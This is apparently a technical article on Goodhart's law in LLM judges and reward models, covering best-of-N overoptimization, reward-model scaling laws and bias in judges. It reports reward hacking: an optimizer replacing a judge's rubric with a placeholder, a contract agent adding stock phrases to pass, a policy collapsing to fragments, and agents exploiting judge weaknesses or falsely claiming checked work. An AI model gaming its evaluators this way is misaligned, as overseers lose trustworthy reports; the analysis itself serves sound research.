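In an example from Gans, a generator trains against a judge score that is 60% true quality and 40% a feature unrelated to quality. The bad output has far more of this feature than the other two outputs. As training becomes more aggressive, the generator produces the bad output more often. Average quality first rises from 0.743 to about 0.86, because mediocre outputs disappear before the bad one becomes dominant, and then falls towards 0.4.

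Best-of-N is just as easy to work out. The bad output wins whenever it appears among the N draws, which has probability $1 - 0.98^N$. The mediocre output wins only if all N draws are mediocre, with probability $0.49^N$. The good output wins in the remaining cases. Expected quality is therefore

$$0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.98^N - 0.3 \times 0.49^N.$$

| N | Winner's judge score | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|
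| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Quality peaks at N = 4. Extra draws mainly replace mediocre outputs with good ones up to that point, but after it they mainly give the bad output more chances to appear. From N = 19 onwards, the user would do better with a single random draw. Between N = 4 and N = 100, quality falls by 0.378 while the judge score rises by only 0.024.

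This judge would pass the test that the Gaussian model recommends, because its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality on this prompt. The best judge in Landesberg's experiments had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70. If scores and quality were jointly normal, a judge with a correlation of 0.88 would achieve 88% of the gain from perfect selection at any N. This judge achieves 74% of that gain at N = 4 and does harm from N = 19. The correlation weights each output by how often the generator produces it, so the bad output has a weight of only 2%. Selection changes those weights, and at N = 100 the judge picks the bad output 87% of the time.

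### The experiment of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of rise and fall in real reward models. Their generator was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of the generator's responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and used them as judges. Because a model supplied the gold scores, they could evaluate far more winners than human raters could have read.

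They put the gold scores on a scale where the generator's ordinary outputs average 0. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the winner's average gold score under best-of-N followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge. Setting the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with height $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The gold score returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence.

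This makes the decline slow when measured in samples. If the peak comes at 4 nats (N ≈ 150), the law predicts that best-of-60,000 (10 nats) would keep 66% of the peak gain, and that quality would not return to its starting level until 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. In Gans's example, the gain was gone by N = 19. The difference arises partly because the law describes an average over many prompts, and the judge's worst mistakes appear at different values of N on different prompts.

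The results for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", show how much the average smooths out. The judge was small, with 12 million parameters.

| N | Winning answer, in brief | Judge score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
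| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is selected at N = 10 and then loses to worse ones, but the gold score later recovers and is highest at N = 30,000. The gold standard also scores the pothole above the sponge, so it too is an imperfect judge of riddles. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap between their gold labels and what people want, but their experiment does not measure it.

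Larger judges gave better results. As the number of parameters grew, both coefficients changed smoothly and $\beta$ fell, so quality declined less steeply. More training data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons, but with fewer, judges of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two judges with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand selection about equally well, whether they reached that error through size or through data.

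### What the two coefficients measure

Gao and colleagues interpret the two terms of the law as two kinds of Goodhart failure. The winner's judge score grew roughly in proportion to $d$. With a perfect judge, the gold score would grow at the same rate, so they attribute the difference between that rate and $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, reasoning that selection moves the outputs away from those the judge was trained on. They expect causal Goodhart to look like the regressional kind in their data, and they consider their models too weak to produce the adversarial kind.

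A simple model shows why extremal failure could produce a law of this form. Suppose quality depends on one normally distributed feature $x$, such as length, and equals $x - cx^2$ for some small positive $c$. The judge has learned from ordinary outputs that more is better, so its score is just $x$. For large N, the winner's $x$ is close to $\sqrt{2 \log N}$, or about $\sqrt{2}\,d$. The winner's quality is then about

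$$\sqrt{2}\,d - 2c\,d^2,$$

which has exactly the form of Gao and colleagues' law. The judge's score is noiseless, the score and the quality start out with the same slope, and the whole decline comes from model insufficiency, as their interpretation says it should.

$\beta$ is harder to interpret if the judge is also noisy. With independent noise of variance $v$ in the score, $\alpha$ becomes $\sqrt{2/(1+v)}$ and $\beta$ shrinks to $2c/(1+v)$. A noisier judge selects less strongly for length, so it takes more selection to reach the lengths at which quality suffers. Quality therefore peaks later, but about as high as before. In this model, $\beta$ depends on both failures, and a small $\beta$ could mean that the judge is robust or just that it is noisy. The trend with judge size still supports Gao and colleagues' reading, because larger judges are presumably less noisy, which on its own would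 raise $\beta$, yet $\beta$ fell.

Other results support this interpretation less well. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different law, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, and found that a single value of $\alpha$ worked for judges of all sizes, whereas for best-of-N it varied with size. If $\alpha$ reflected how noisy the judge is, it should improve with judge size under both methods. But the two laws have different shapes, so their coefficients may not be comparable. In the law for reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ is the gold score at a divergence of 1 nat. The interpretation of $\alpha$ also relies on judge scores growing in proportion to $d$, and Gao and colleagues report that a straight line fitted them poorly.

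The more direct test would check whether the winners were unlike the judge's training data, but Gao and colleagues report no such measurement. For best-of-N, it is not obvious that they were, because the judges learned from responses by the same generator that supplied the candidates. Each candidate therefore came from the training distribution, and a winner among 60,000 can be unfamiliar only if it belongs to a rare type with few or no examples in the training data.

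The experiment shows that quality rises and then falls, and that the quadratic law describes this well, even far beyond the values of N used to choose it. The fall also rules out independent normal noise as the only problem. But the experiment does not establish that extremal Goodhart caused the fall, because independent errors with heavy tails could also bring quality back towards its starting level, though not below it. Extremal failure remains the most plausible explanation, because Kwa and colleagues found light tails in other reward models and because results improved steadily with judge size.

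### How much selection the judge's training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clear pattern in how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the amount of training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) instead examines the height of the peak. It derives a limit on the gain from selection when the judge has learned from $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence is at most $K$.

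In their model, the qualities of all possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The limit has two parts.

- **Divergence.** A standard inequality about KL divergence implies that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The best choice of $t$ is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
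- **Data.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data contains no information about any other response, so the expected quality of the others is just the average. Any gain must come from the compared responses that are relevant to the prompt, of which there are about $2pM$ at most. The best of that many normal draws is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean.

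Together,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses gives a ranking that achieves the same kind of growth, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. For large budgets, this is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit. Noise in the comparisons makes little difference, because it averages out with enough comparisons.

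The limit grows very slowly with data. If every response is relevant to every prompt, the gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$. Since $K$ is about $\log N - 1$ for best-of-N, the useful number of candidates grows as a power of the number of comparisons. Their two bounds put the exponent between one half and one.

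Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ in an updated version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron family was the gold standard, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were the judges. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the responses. The training data had 300 comparisons for each of up to 1,000 prompts. For evaluation, the generator wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each judge, they found the value of $N$ with the highest average gold score and recorded the gain there.

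Across ten versions of the smallest judge, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gain. Replacing $\sqrt{\log M}$ with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, with $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3%, and with $M$ itself 57.1%. The results were similar for the larger judges and for a method that favours high-scoring responses without always taking the top one. They also held when noise reversed a third of the labels, although the fits were somewhat looser, at about 95 to 96%.

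These fits show convincingly that returns to data diminish quickly, but they are weaker evidence for the square root, because $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ are almost linear functions of each other between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The two were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest judge, and $\log M$ fitted that judge slightly better with noisy labels. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger judges with exact labels.

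The experiment also does not test the theory's mechanism. In the theory, comparisons help only with responses that appeared in them, and generalisation is represented only through $p$, the overlap between prompts. In the experiment, every evaluation prompt and response was new to the judge, so all of the gain came from generalisation. The researchers also increased $M$ by adding prompts. The judge with 600 comparisons had seen two prompts and the one with 300,000 had seen 1,000, so the gain could have come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.

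Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising against a reward model resembles the very simple task of choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. This is close to the regressional picture in the previous section, and suggests that the height of the peak depends mostly on how accurate the judge is. The normal draws are an idealisation, since the gold scores for all four prompts they examined were skewed towards low values.

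Their theory predicts that quality levels off, because once $K$ exceeds the limit set by the data, extra selection brings no further gain. It does not explain why quality falls after the peak. The judge in their proof scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons, so the winner's expected score equals its expected quality, however hard the selection. A response unlike anything in the data gets an average score, so it is not unduly likely to win. Real reward models, however, extrapolate, and sometimes give very high scores to outputs about which their training data contains almost no information. If the extremal reading by Gao and colleagues is right, this extrapolation caused the decline they measured.

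Gao and colleagues' formula for the height of the peak, $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, requires measuring both coefficients for the judge in question, whereas Aouad and colleagues predict how the height should grow as the judge gets more data. Only Gao and colleagues' law describes the decline after the peak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a related theory of more severe losses. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, it shows that when an agent selects among a very large number of outcomes, the result is catastrophic with high probability.

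### Learned judges and executed programs

In both of these experiments, the gold standard was another reward model, which might share some of the judges' mistakes. Programs allow a cleaner comparison because a computer can check them by running them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared selecting programs with a learned judge to selecting them by execution, first in a toy language and then with real language models.

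The toy language has six instructions: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. Each task has a hidden program of four instructions, and the candidates are random programs, not programs written by a language model. A candidate's quality is the share of eight input–output examples it reproduces. The learned judge is a linear regression that predicts quality from a program's length and from how often each instruction and each pair of neighbouring instructions occurs. Reddy M and Karmakar fitted it separately for each of 60 tasks, using 1,000 random programs of known quality.

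A random program had an average quality of 0.079. Selecting the winner by execution raised quality steadily to 0.83 at N = 2,048. With the learned judge, quality peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the winner's judge score kept rising. This is a clear case of model insufficiency, since what a program does depends on the whole sequence of instructions and the judge uses only counts. A quality of 0.10 is still slightly better than a random program's, so Reddy M and Karmakar overstate the result when they write that selection "inverts" the judge. Execution also has an unrealistic advantage here, because the same examples are used to select the winner and to measure its quality.

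The fall did not reappear in a larger version, whose language had ten instructions and about ten billion possible programs. The researchers registered their predictions for this version in advance. They compared the linear judge with a stronger one, a set of decision trees using 359 features.

| | Linear judge | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true quality | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Quality at N = 4,096 | 0.184 | 0.357 |
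| Share of the quality that execution achieved | 32% | 59% |
| Trend at high N | Flat after N = 256 | Still rising |

The linear judge's quality had been 0.191 at N = 256, and the small decline from there was not statistically significant. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted a clear fall and report that this prediction failed. But both judges did worse than the Gaussian model predicts from their correlations, and the linear judge fell short of the model's prediction on 76% of tasks. Extremal failure can therefore show up as a smaller gain than expected even when quality never falls, and someone who looks only for a fall would miss it.

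In the tests with real models, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to two sets of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval. Haiku itself and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the solutions without running them, and the problems' unit tests were the gold standard. On MBPP, the solutions that Haiku picked had 83.5% of the quality of the best available ones at N = 2 and 72.9% at N = 32. On HumanEval, the share fell from 88.9% to 75.0%. Sonnet's share on MBPP fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

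The drop in Haiku's share is an example of Goodhart's law, as Reddy M and Karmakar say, but it is not evidence of extremal failure. With N = 1, any judge has a share of 100%, since there is nothing to choose between. Ordinary noise then lowers the share as N grows, because a perfect judge makes better use of the extra candidates. Their own analysis supports this explanation. They predicted the share for each of 21 problems from the rank correlation between score and quality, assuming that the ranks behave like those of jointly normal variables, and the median error was about 4%. At N = 32, which is 2.5 nats at most, regressional Goodhart is enough to explain these judges' losses. The same method was less accurate for the toy programs, with an error of about 14 points.

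Thirty-two candidates may be too few to reach outputs on which a language model is badly wrong as a judge. Training the generator against the judge takes it much further toward such outputs. In another experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP for 400 steps, using a simple judge that predicted test results from surface features of the code and its syntax. They fitted the judge to 1,600 of the model's own solutions before training and did not update it. The judge score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The score on the real tests rose to 0.62 early in training and then fell to 0.06. By then the model was writing fragments of about 17 tokens (pieces of words). In a matching run, the researchers regularly refitted the judge to new test results, and solutions stayed at about 44 tokens. These figures come from a single run of each kind, and the judge was deliberately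 crude.

Best-of-N can return such a fragment only if the generator produces one among its N draws. With the untrained Qwen model, that might take a very large N, so the judge's high scores for fragments would do the user little harm. Training removed that protection by making the fragments common. The frequency of extremal failure therefore depends on the generator as well as the judge, and a test of the judge on one generator's outputs may be a poor guide to how it will perform on another's.

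## Causal: features that raise the score but not the quality

Best-of-N chooses among existing outputs, but many systems also change how the generator writes, for example by showing it the judge's criteria or asking it to revise after criticism. The generator may then add a feature that usually accompanies quality, such as length, without improving the quality. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example when describing this failure in *Goodhart Taxonomy* in 2017, but several have since appeared in language models that follow instructions.

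### Three kinds of intervention

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds by where the variable sits in the causal diagram, whose arrows run from cause to effect.

- *Shared cause* (quality ← X → score). Informative answers are better, and they are also longer, which a judge may reward. Telling the generator to include everything relevant raises X, the informativeness, and so raises both quality and score.
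- *Intermediary* (quality → X → score). A generator that has solved a problem tends to state its answer confidently, and the judge rewards the confidence. Telling the generator to sound confident raises the scores of right and wrong answers alike.
- *Metric manipulation* (the score itself). Someone sets the score without touching anything that affects quality, like a teacher who alters grades.

Raising a shared cause can help the user, but it makes the judge less useful afterwards. Suppose quality and score each equal a shared cause X plus a separate error, where X and both errors are independent with variance 1. Quality and score then have a correlation of 0.5. If an instruction fixes X at 2 for every candidate, average quality rises by 2, but the correlation falls to zero because only the errors still vary. Best-of-N selection would then no longer improve quality. Fixing an intermediary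 also removes the correlation, but doesn't raise quality.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives an example of metric manipulation. One language model, the judge, rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. At one point the second model replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the surrounding software recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's original ratings were, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

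### Whether choosing counts as intervening

Best-of-N cannot produce causal Goodhart under Garrabrant's test, but Gao and colleagues apply the term to selection too. They treat causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional kind, with noise as a special case. Noise is correlated with the score, but more noise does not cause more quality. In their example of informative answers, length is also correlated with the score, but making an answer longer does not make it better.

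A small example shows where the two views differ. A draft's quality is its informativeness, and its length is its informativeness plus padding. Informativeness and padding are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge gives longer drafts higher scores.

| Procedure | Length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary draft | 0 | 0 |
| Longest of 16 ordinary drafts | 2.50 | 1.25 |
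| One draft with 2.5 units of extra padding | 2.50 | 0 |
| Longest of 16 equally informative drafts | 1.77 | 0 |

Long drafts tend to be informative, so choosing the longest of 16 ordinary drafts improves quality even though length does not cause quality. Length here is the better judge from the earlier Gaussian table, and the only failure is regressional. Telling the generator to write longer gives the same length and the same score, but if it complies by padding, quality doesn't change.

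Garrabrant defines an intervention as changing a candidate or the process that writes it. Choosing a draft changes neither, so the usual relationship between length and quality still holds. Gao and colleagues look at the winning outputs as a group. Selection has made these outputs longer, but the extra length hasn't made them better, so Gao and colleagues count this as a causal failure.

In their account, selection also produces longer answers that are no better, but only in the last row of the table. A judge may have learned from many prompts and generators, across which informativeness varied greatly. If one generator's 16 drafts for one prompt are all equally informative, their lengths differ only in padding. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored shared cause and say it resembles extremal Goodhart, because the judge is now scoring drafts where the old correlation between length and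 informativeness is absent. It would also help explain the gap Landesberg found between global and within-prompt correlations.

Garrabrant's definition is more useful for designing a system, because it determines what evidence is needed. A sample of ordinary drafts for the same prompt, with trusted quality labels, would be enough to predict the second and fourth rows. Predicting the third requires making the generator write longer and measuring whether its answers improve, because no correlation among ordinary drafts can predict that result. The answers might improve, since a generator asked for more words could include more information.

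Interventions can also affect a later round of selection. If an instruction adds the same amount of padding to every draft, the ranking doesn't change and best-of-16 still gives a quality of 1.25. If the drafts respond unevenly, so that the variance of padding rises from 1 to 4, quality falls to 0.79. If the instruction sets an exact word count and every draft meets it, the judge chooses at random.

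### Where interventions enter a pipeline

A generator's outputs can change in response to the judge in at least four ways. The generator may be given the judge's rubric, revise its work using the judge's comments, receive a prompt that someone has optimised against the judge, or train on the judge's scores (covered in a later section).

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these routes with selection. Selection can return only outputs the generator has already produced, whereas a new prompt changes many outputs at once and applies to every later input. People can read a prompt, but the length of an edit is not a reliable measure of how much it changes behaviour. Even a short edit may change behaviour greatly, so limiting the size of edits does not limit the KL divergence.

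Even a small divergence can do harm if the judge is wrong about common outputs. In one of Wahi's examples, the generator gives a worthless answer half the time, and the judge scores that answer highest. A restricted adjustment, meant to represent a change of prompt, raises the average judge score from 0.75 to 0.87 but lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.04. The divergence is only about 0.44 nats, roughly what the formula gives for best-of-3.

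### Revising on the judge's comments

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, combined the first two routes. They had a model act as both author and judge on 23 college application essays, with the same rubric in both roles. In each of five cycles, the judge commented on the essay and marked it out of 10, and the author then rewrote it. Three human annotators with a background in the humanities marked each version using the same rubric.

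With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's marks started close to the human ones and then rose well above them, while the human marks fell in the last round. The two agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's marks were still too high, but the human marks rose towards the end. In one example, the first rewrite mostly varied the wording and left the story almost unchanged, but the judge's mark rose from 5 to 7 for style and from 5 to 8 for details.

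Much of the score inflation that Pan and colleagues found seems to have come from the conversation and not from the essays. In their control experiment, GPT-3.5 marked the same essays without seeing the earlier conversation, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's marks and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge, being the same model, misread the rubric in the same way, and that the essays came to exploit this. But such essays should also have fooled GPT-3.5 in the control experiment. The inflation therefore seems closer to metric manipulation than to an effect of style.

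In a more recent experiment with an objective gold standard, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into HTML, judged the result and revised it seven times (Kim, 2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*). A fixed algorithm scored each version's similarity to the correct table from 0 to 1. Over 476 financial tables, average similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.772; 42% of tables got worse and 24% got better. Over 272 tables from more varied documents, the average hardly changed.

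When Kim replaced the judge's comments with a general request to improve the table, the average loss was the same on the 99 tables that both versions of the loop completed, so the request to revise was enough to cause the damage. The comments did mislead the generator in some cases. In one, the judge objected to a section label in an ordinary cell, and the generator turned it into a merged header, which did not match the correct table.

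An instruction to keep the table's structure unless the image clearly contradicted it reduced severe losses, meaning drops of more than 0.10. Without comments from the judge, the share of financial tables with severe losses fell from 3.6% to 0.8%, though average quality did not improve. The average loss from revision is less certain, since it was only 0.003 when Kim reran the loop on all 476 tables without comments. Some of the loss also reflects the dataset's formatting conventions, which a user might not share. A fall in quality during revision is therefore weak evidence of Goodhart's law unless there is a control in which the generator revises but gets no comments from the judge.

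### Optimising a prompt against the judge

The clearest case of an intermediary intervention comes from Wahi's work on automated contract review. An agent decided whether a clause broke company policy, marked the offending text and explained its reasoning. A language-model judge checked whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's. Another model repeatedly rewrote the agent's prompt and kept changes that improved the results.

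The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. Reviewers who understand a violation tend to use those terms, so they were a reasonable sign of good reasoning. The optimiser then had the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding violations did not change.

This is an observation from a production system, not a controlled experiment. Most test suites of this kind had fewer than 20 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. But the rise is far larger than the one-case difference that Wahi typically saw when rerunning an unchanged suite.

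Checking the new prompt with a second judge helps only if that judge does not reward the same features. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reports that prompts tuned against a lenient judge of legal answers also did well with a strict judge, sometimes better than prompts tuned against the strict judge directly. Prompts tuned against the strict judge transferred less well to the lenient one. The gains that carried over could be real improvements or the result of biases the judges share, and we cannot tell which from the two judges' scores.

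### Length, format and confidence

To find out whether a feature causes higher scores, it is not enough to compare answers that have it with answers that lack it. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a judge that cares only about typos will appear to reward positive sentiment. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore define a feature's effect as the average change in score when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed:

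$$\mathbb{E}[S(Y(1)) - S(Y(0))],$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the feature.

A language model can write the second version, but it may also correct typos or improve the formatting. Reber and colleagues therefore add the feature in one rewrite, remove it in another, and compare the two rewrites, both of which have had their typos corrected. The estimate is unbiased if the side effects are the same whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and if their effect on the score is additive. Length may violate the first condition, because lengthening an answer tends to add facts.

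In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method to test four reward models and three language-model judges on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They collected human preferences on 100 pairs for each feature. The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

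A feature's effect on the score is a problem only to the extent that it differs from the feature's effect on quality. The preference for lists was the strongest, but it was not the worst error, because people liked lists too and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The language-model judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

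The result for length is harder to interpret, because the content did not always stay fixed. In a sample pair about exercise, the longer answer also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. A judge that prefers it might be rewarding the extra detail.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, controlled content more tightly. They paired a correct answer with a subtly flawed one, then padded the flawed one to about twice its length. A judge passed if it chose the correct answer both before and after the padding. On the full set of about 2,100 pairs, most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most tests. On 245 harder pairs, the best and worst judges were 74 percentage points apart on the padding test.

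That gap overstates the usual effect of length, because the harder pairs were the ones at least one judge had got wrong, and a judge failed the test even if it had already chosen the flawed answer before the padding was added. The full set shows that many judges can resist plain padding when the difference in content is clear enough. Length is more likely to decide between candidates that are otherwise hard to tell apart, as candidates from a single generator often are.

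Length effects also depend on the judge. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers suppressed an internal model feature that they associated with empathy, and GPT-4o's score for one kind of empathy fell by 0.40 points. GPT-4o gave about two thirds of a point more for every extra 100 words. After the researchers adjusted for length and prompt, the fall was 0.13 points and no longer statistically significant. A classifier trained to measure empathy did not give longer text higher scores.

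There is less evidence about confident wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined why two versions of a Gemma judge scored the same texts differently. Length and style were the features most strongly correlated with the difference. But shortening 24 texts by about a third, without removing any technical claims, hardly changed it. Removing hedging and rhetorical emphasis had no clear effect either. The test measured only the difference between the two versions, so both might still reward confidence equally.

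Explicit claims of success may raise scores more than tone does. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes trained generators whose answers received high marks and included claims that they were correct. The marks fell when the judge regraded the answers under an instruction not to reward such claims. The instruction also required the judge to quote supporting text, so the claims may not account for the whole fall.

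### Teaching a judge to ignore a feature

The simplest remedy is to subtract the feature's estimated effect. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this for length. The researchers asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed interpretations of medical reports and estimated how much scores rose with length. They then adjusted every model's score to a common reference length. But a detailed interpretation may also contain more correct findings, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the bias.

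In Wahi's experience, rewriting a judge's instructions had little effect. Over four rounds of tighter definitions, score caps and verification steps, a judge of code quality never exceeded its initial 46.3% exact agreement with the reference ratings. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%, a gain of only three repositories out of 54, and a model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54.

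Another approach is to change the judge's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers in which neither showed the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the worse answer, and trained reward models to keep preferring the better one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with nearly all of the improvement coming from two features. Their performance on a general benchmark of reward models was essentially unchanged.

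| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The design of the training pairs plausibly caused the two increases. The answer with the added feature always loses, so the judge learns to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. Before training, the reward models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less than people did, and training pushed them too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a similar problem in reward models trained to have no length bias. A correction based on one model's internal activations still changed its scores for long answers by up to 20%, partly to undo an overcorrection.

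*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) directly trains the judge to ignore features that don't affect quality by adding pairs that it should score as ties. One way to make such a pair is to attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so differences in length or polish should not affect the score. Other pairs improve or worsen a feature that does affect quality, so that the judge stays sensitive to it.

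With tied pairs, nobody needs to list the unwanted features. But the pairs can cover only features that vary among the answers in the training data. The judge might also learn only that irrelevant answers are equally bad, and still reward polish in relevant ones.

Methods that do rely on a list of features leave the generator free to use any feature not on it. Suppose a judge gives equal undeserved credit for each of ten independent features, and a new prompt can move answers a fixed total distance in any combination of them. The largest undeserved gain is proportional to the square root of the number of features the judge still rewards. Correcting five of the ten leaves 71% of the possible gain, and correcting nine leaves 32%. A partial correction helps more under selection, because the features act as noise, and correcting five of them halves its variance.

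In practice, people find the missing features only after something has exploited them. The five features Bharadwaj and colleagues tested do not include claims of correctness. Wahi could tell that the new preamble was worthless because the contract tests also checked the agent's decisions and the passages it marked against human labels, without using the judge.

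## Adversarial: candidates made to win the judge's approval

Padding and stock phrases can mislead a judge without anyone intending it. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent uses its knowledge of the judge's weaknesses to choose what the judge sees. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model for each of their two types of agent, one that already had its own goal and one whose goal comes from the incentive to score well.

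### An agent that selects first

They name the first model after Campbell's law, the observation that people corrupt a social indicator once decisions depend on it. The agent knows how the judge will select, and it makes its own selection beforehand:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X.$$

Here $G_R$ is true quality, $X$ is the judge's error and $M_R$ is the judge score. $G_A$ is how well a candidate serves the agent, and $M_A$ is the measure the agent uses to decide what to submit. $M_A$ is high if a candidate serves the agent and the judge overrates it, or if a candidate works against the agent and the judge underrates it.

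The generator that aims to promote a product gives answers that are sound or unsound, recommend that product or a rival, and read fluently or clumsily. The judge overrates fluent answers by 1 and underrates clumsy ones by 1. All eight combinations are equally common, but the generator submits only those with $M_A = +1$.

| Submitted answer | $G_R$ | $X$ | $G_A$ | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
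| Sound, fluent, own product | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Unsound, fluent, own product | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Sound, clumsy, rival | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unsound, clumsy, rival | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The agent's filtering changes only which recommendations are fluent. Half of the submitted answers still recommend the product, and average quality and fluency are unchanged, so auditing any one of these features would reveal nothing wrong.

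The judge's selection then favors answers that recommend the product. If the judge rejects only the lowest-scoring quarter, two thirds of the remaining answers recommend it. Under best-of-N the share is 69% for N = 2, 84% for N = 4 and over 99% for N = 16. Without the agent's filtering it would be 50% for any N. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point with correlations. When $X$ averages zero, $M_A$ and $G_A$ are uncorrelated over all candidates, so the agent's measure looks useless for the agent's purpose. They become correlated only among the candidates the judge selects.

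In this example, the user gets the same quality as without the agent. That changes if the three quantities are independent standard normal variables and the agent submits roughly the top tenth by $M_A$. Large products tend to come from large errors, so the variance of the judge's error among submitted candidates rises from 1 to about 2.3, and the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 to 0.55. If the judge then discards only the lower-scoring half, 89% of the remaining candidates serve the agent.

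In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant assumes a more direct conflict, where the agent's goal and the user's goal depend on the same resources. The user then loses whatever the agent gains, even if the judge's errors are no larger than before.

### An agent rewarded for its score

Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after the story of the bounty on dead cobras. The incentive adds the judge score $M_R$ to the agent's existing goal $G_A$, so its goal becomes $G_A + M_R$.

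In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent finds another cause of the score, one that was constant or unobserved when the user chose the judge. Suppose a user validates a judge on drafts that never claim to have been checked. The validation doesn't test how the judge responds to that claim, so an agent can raise its score by adding it, without improving its work.

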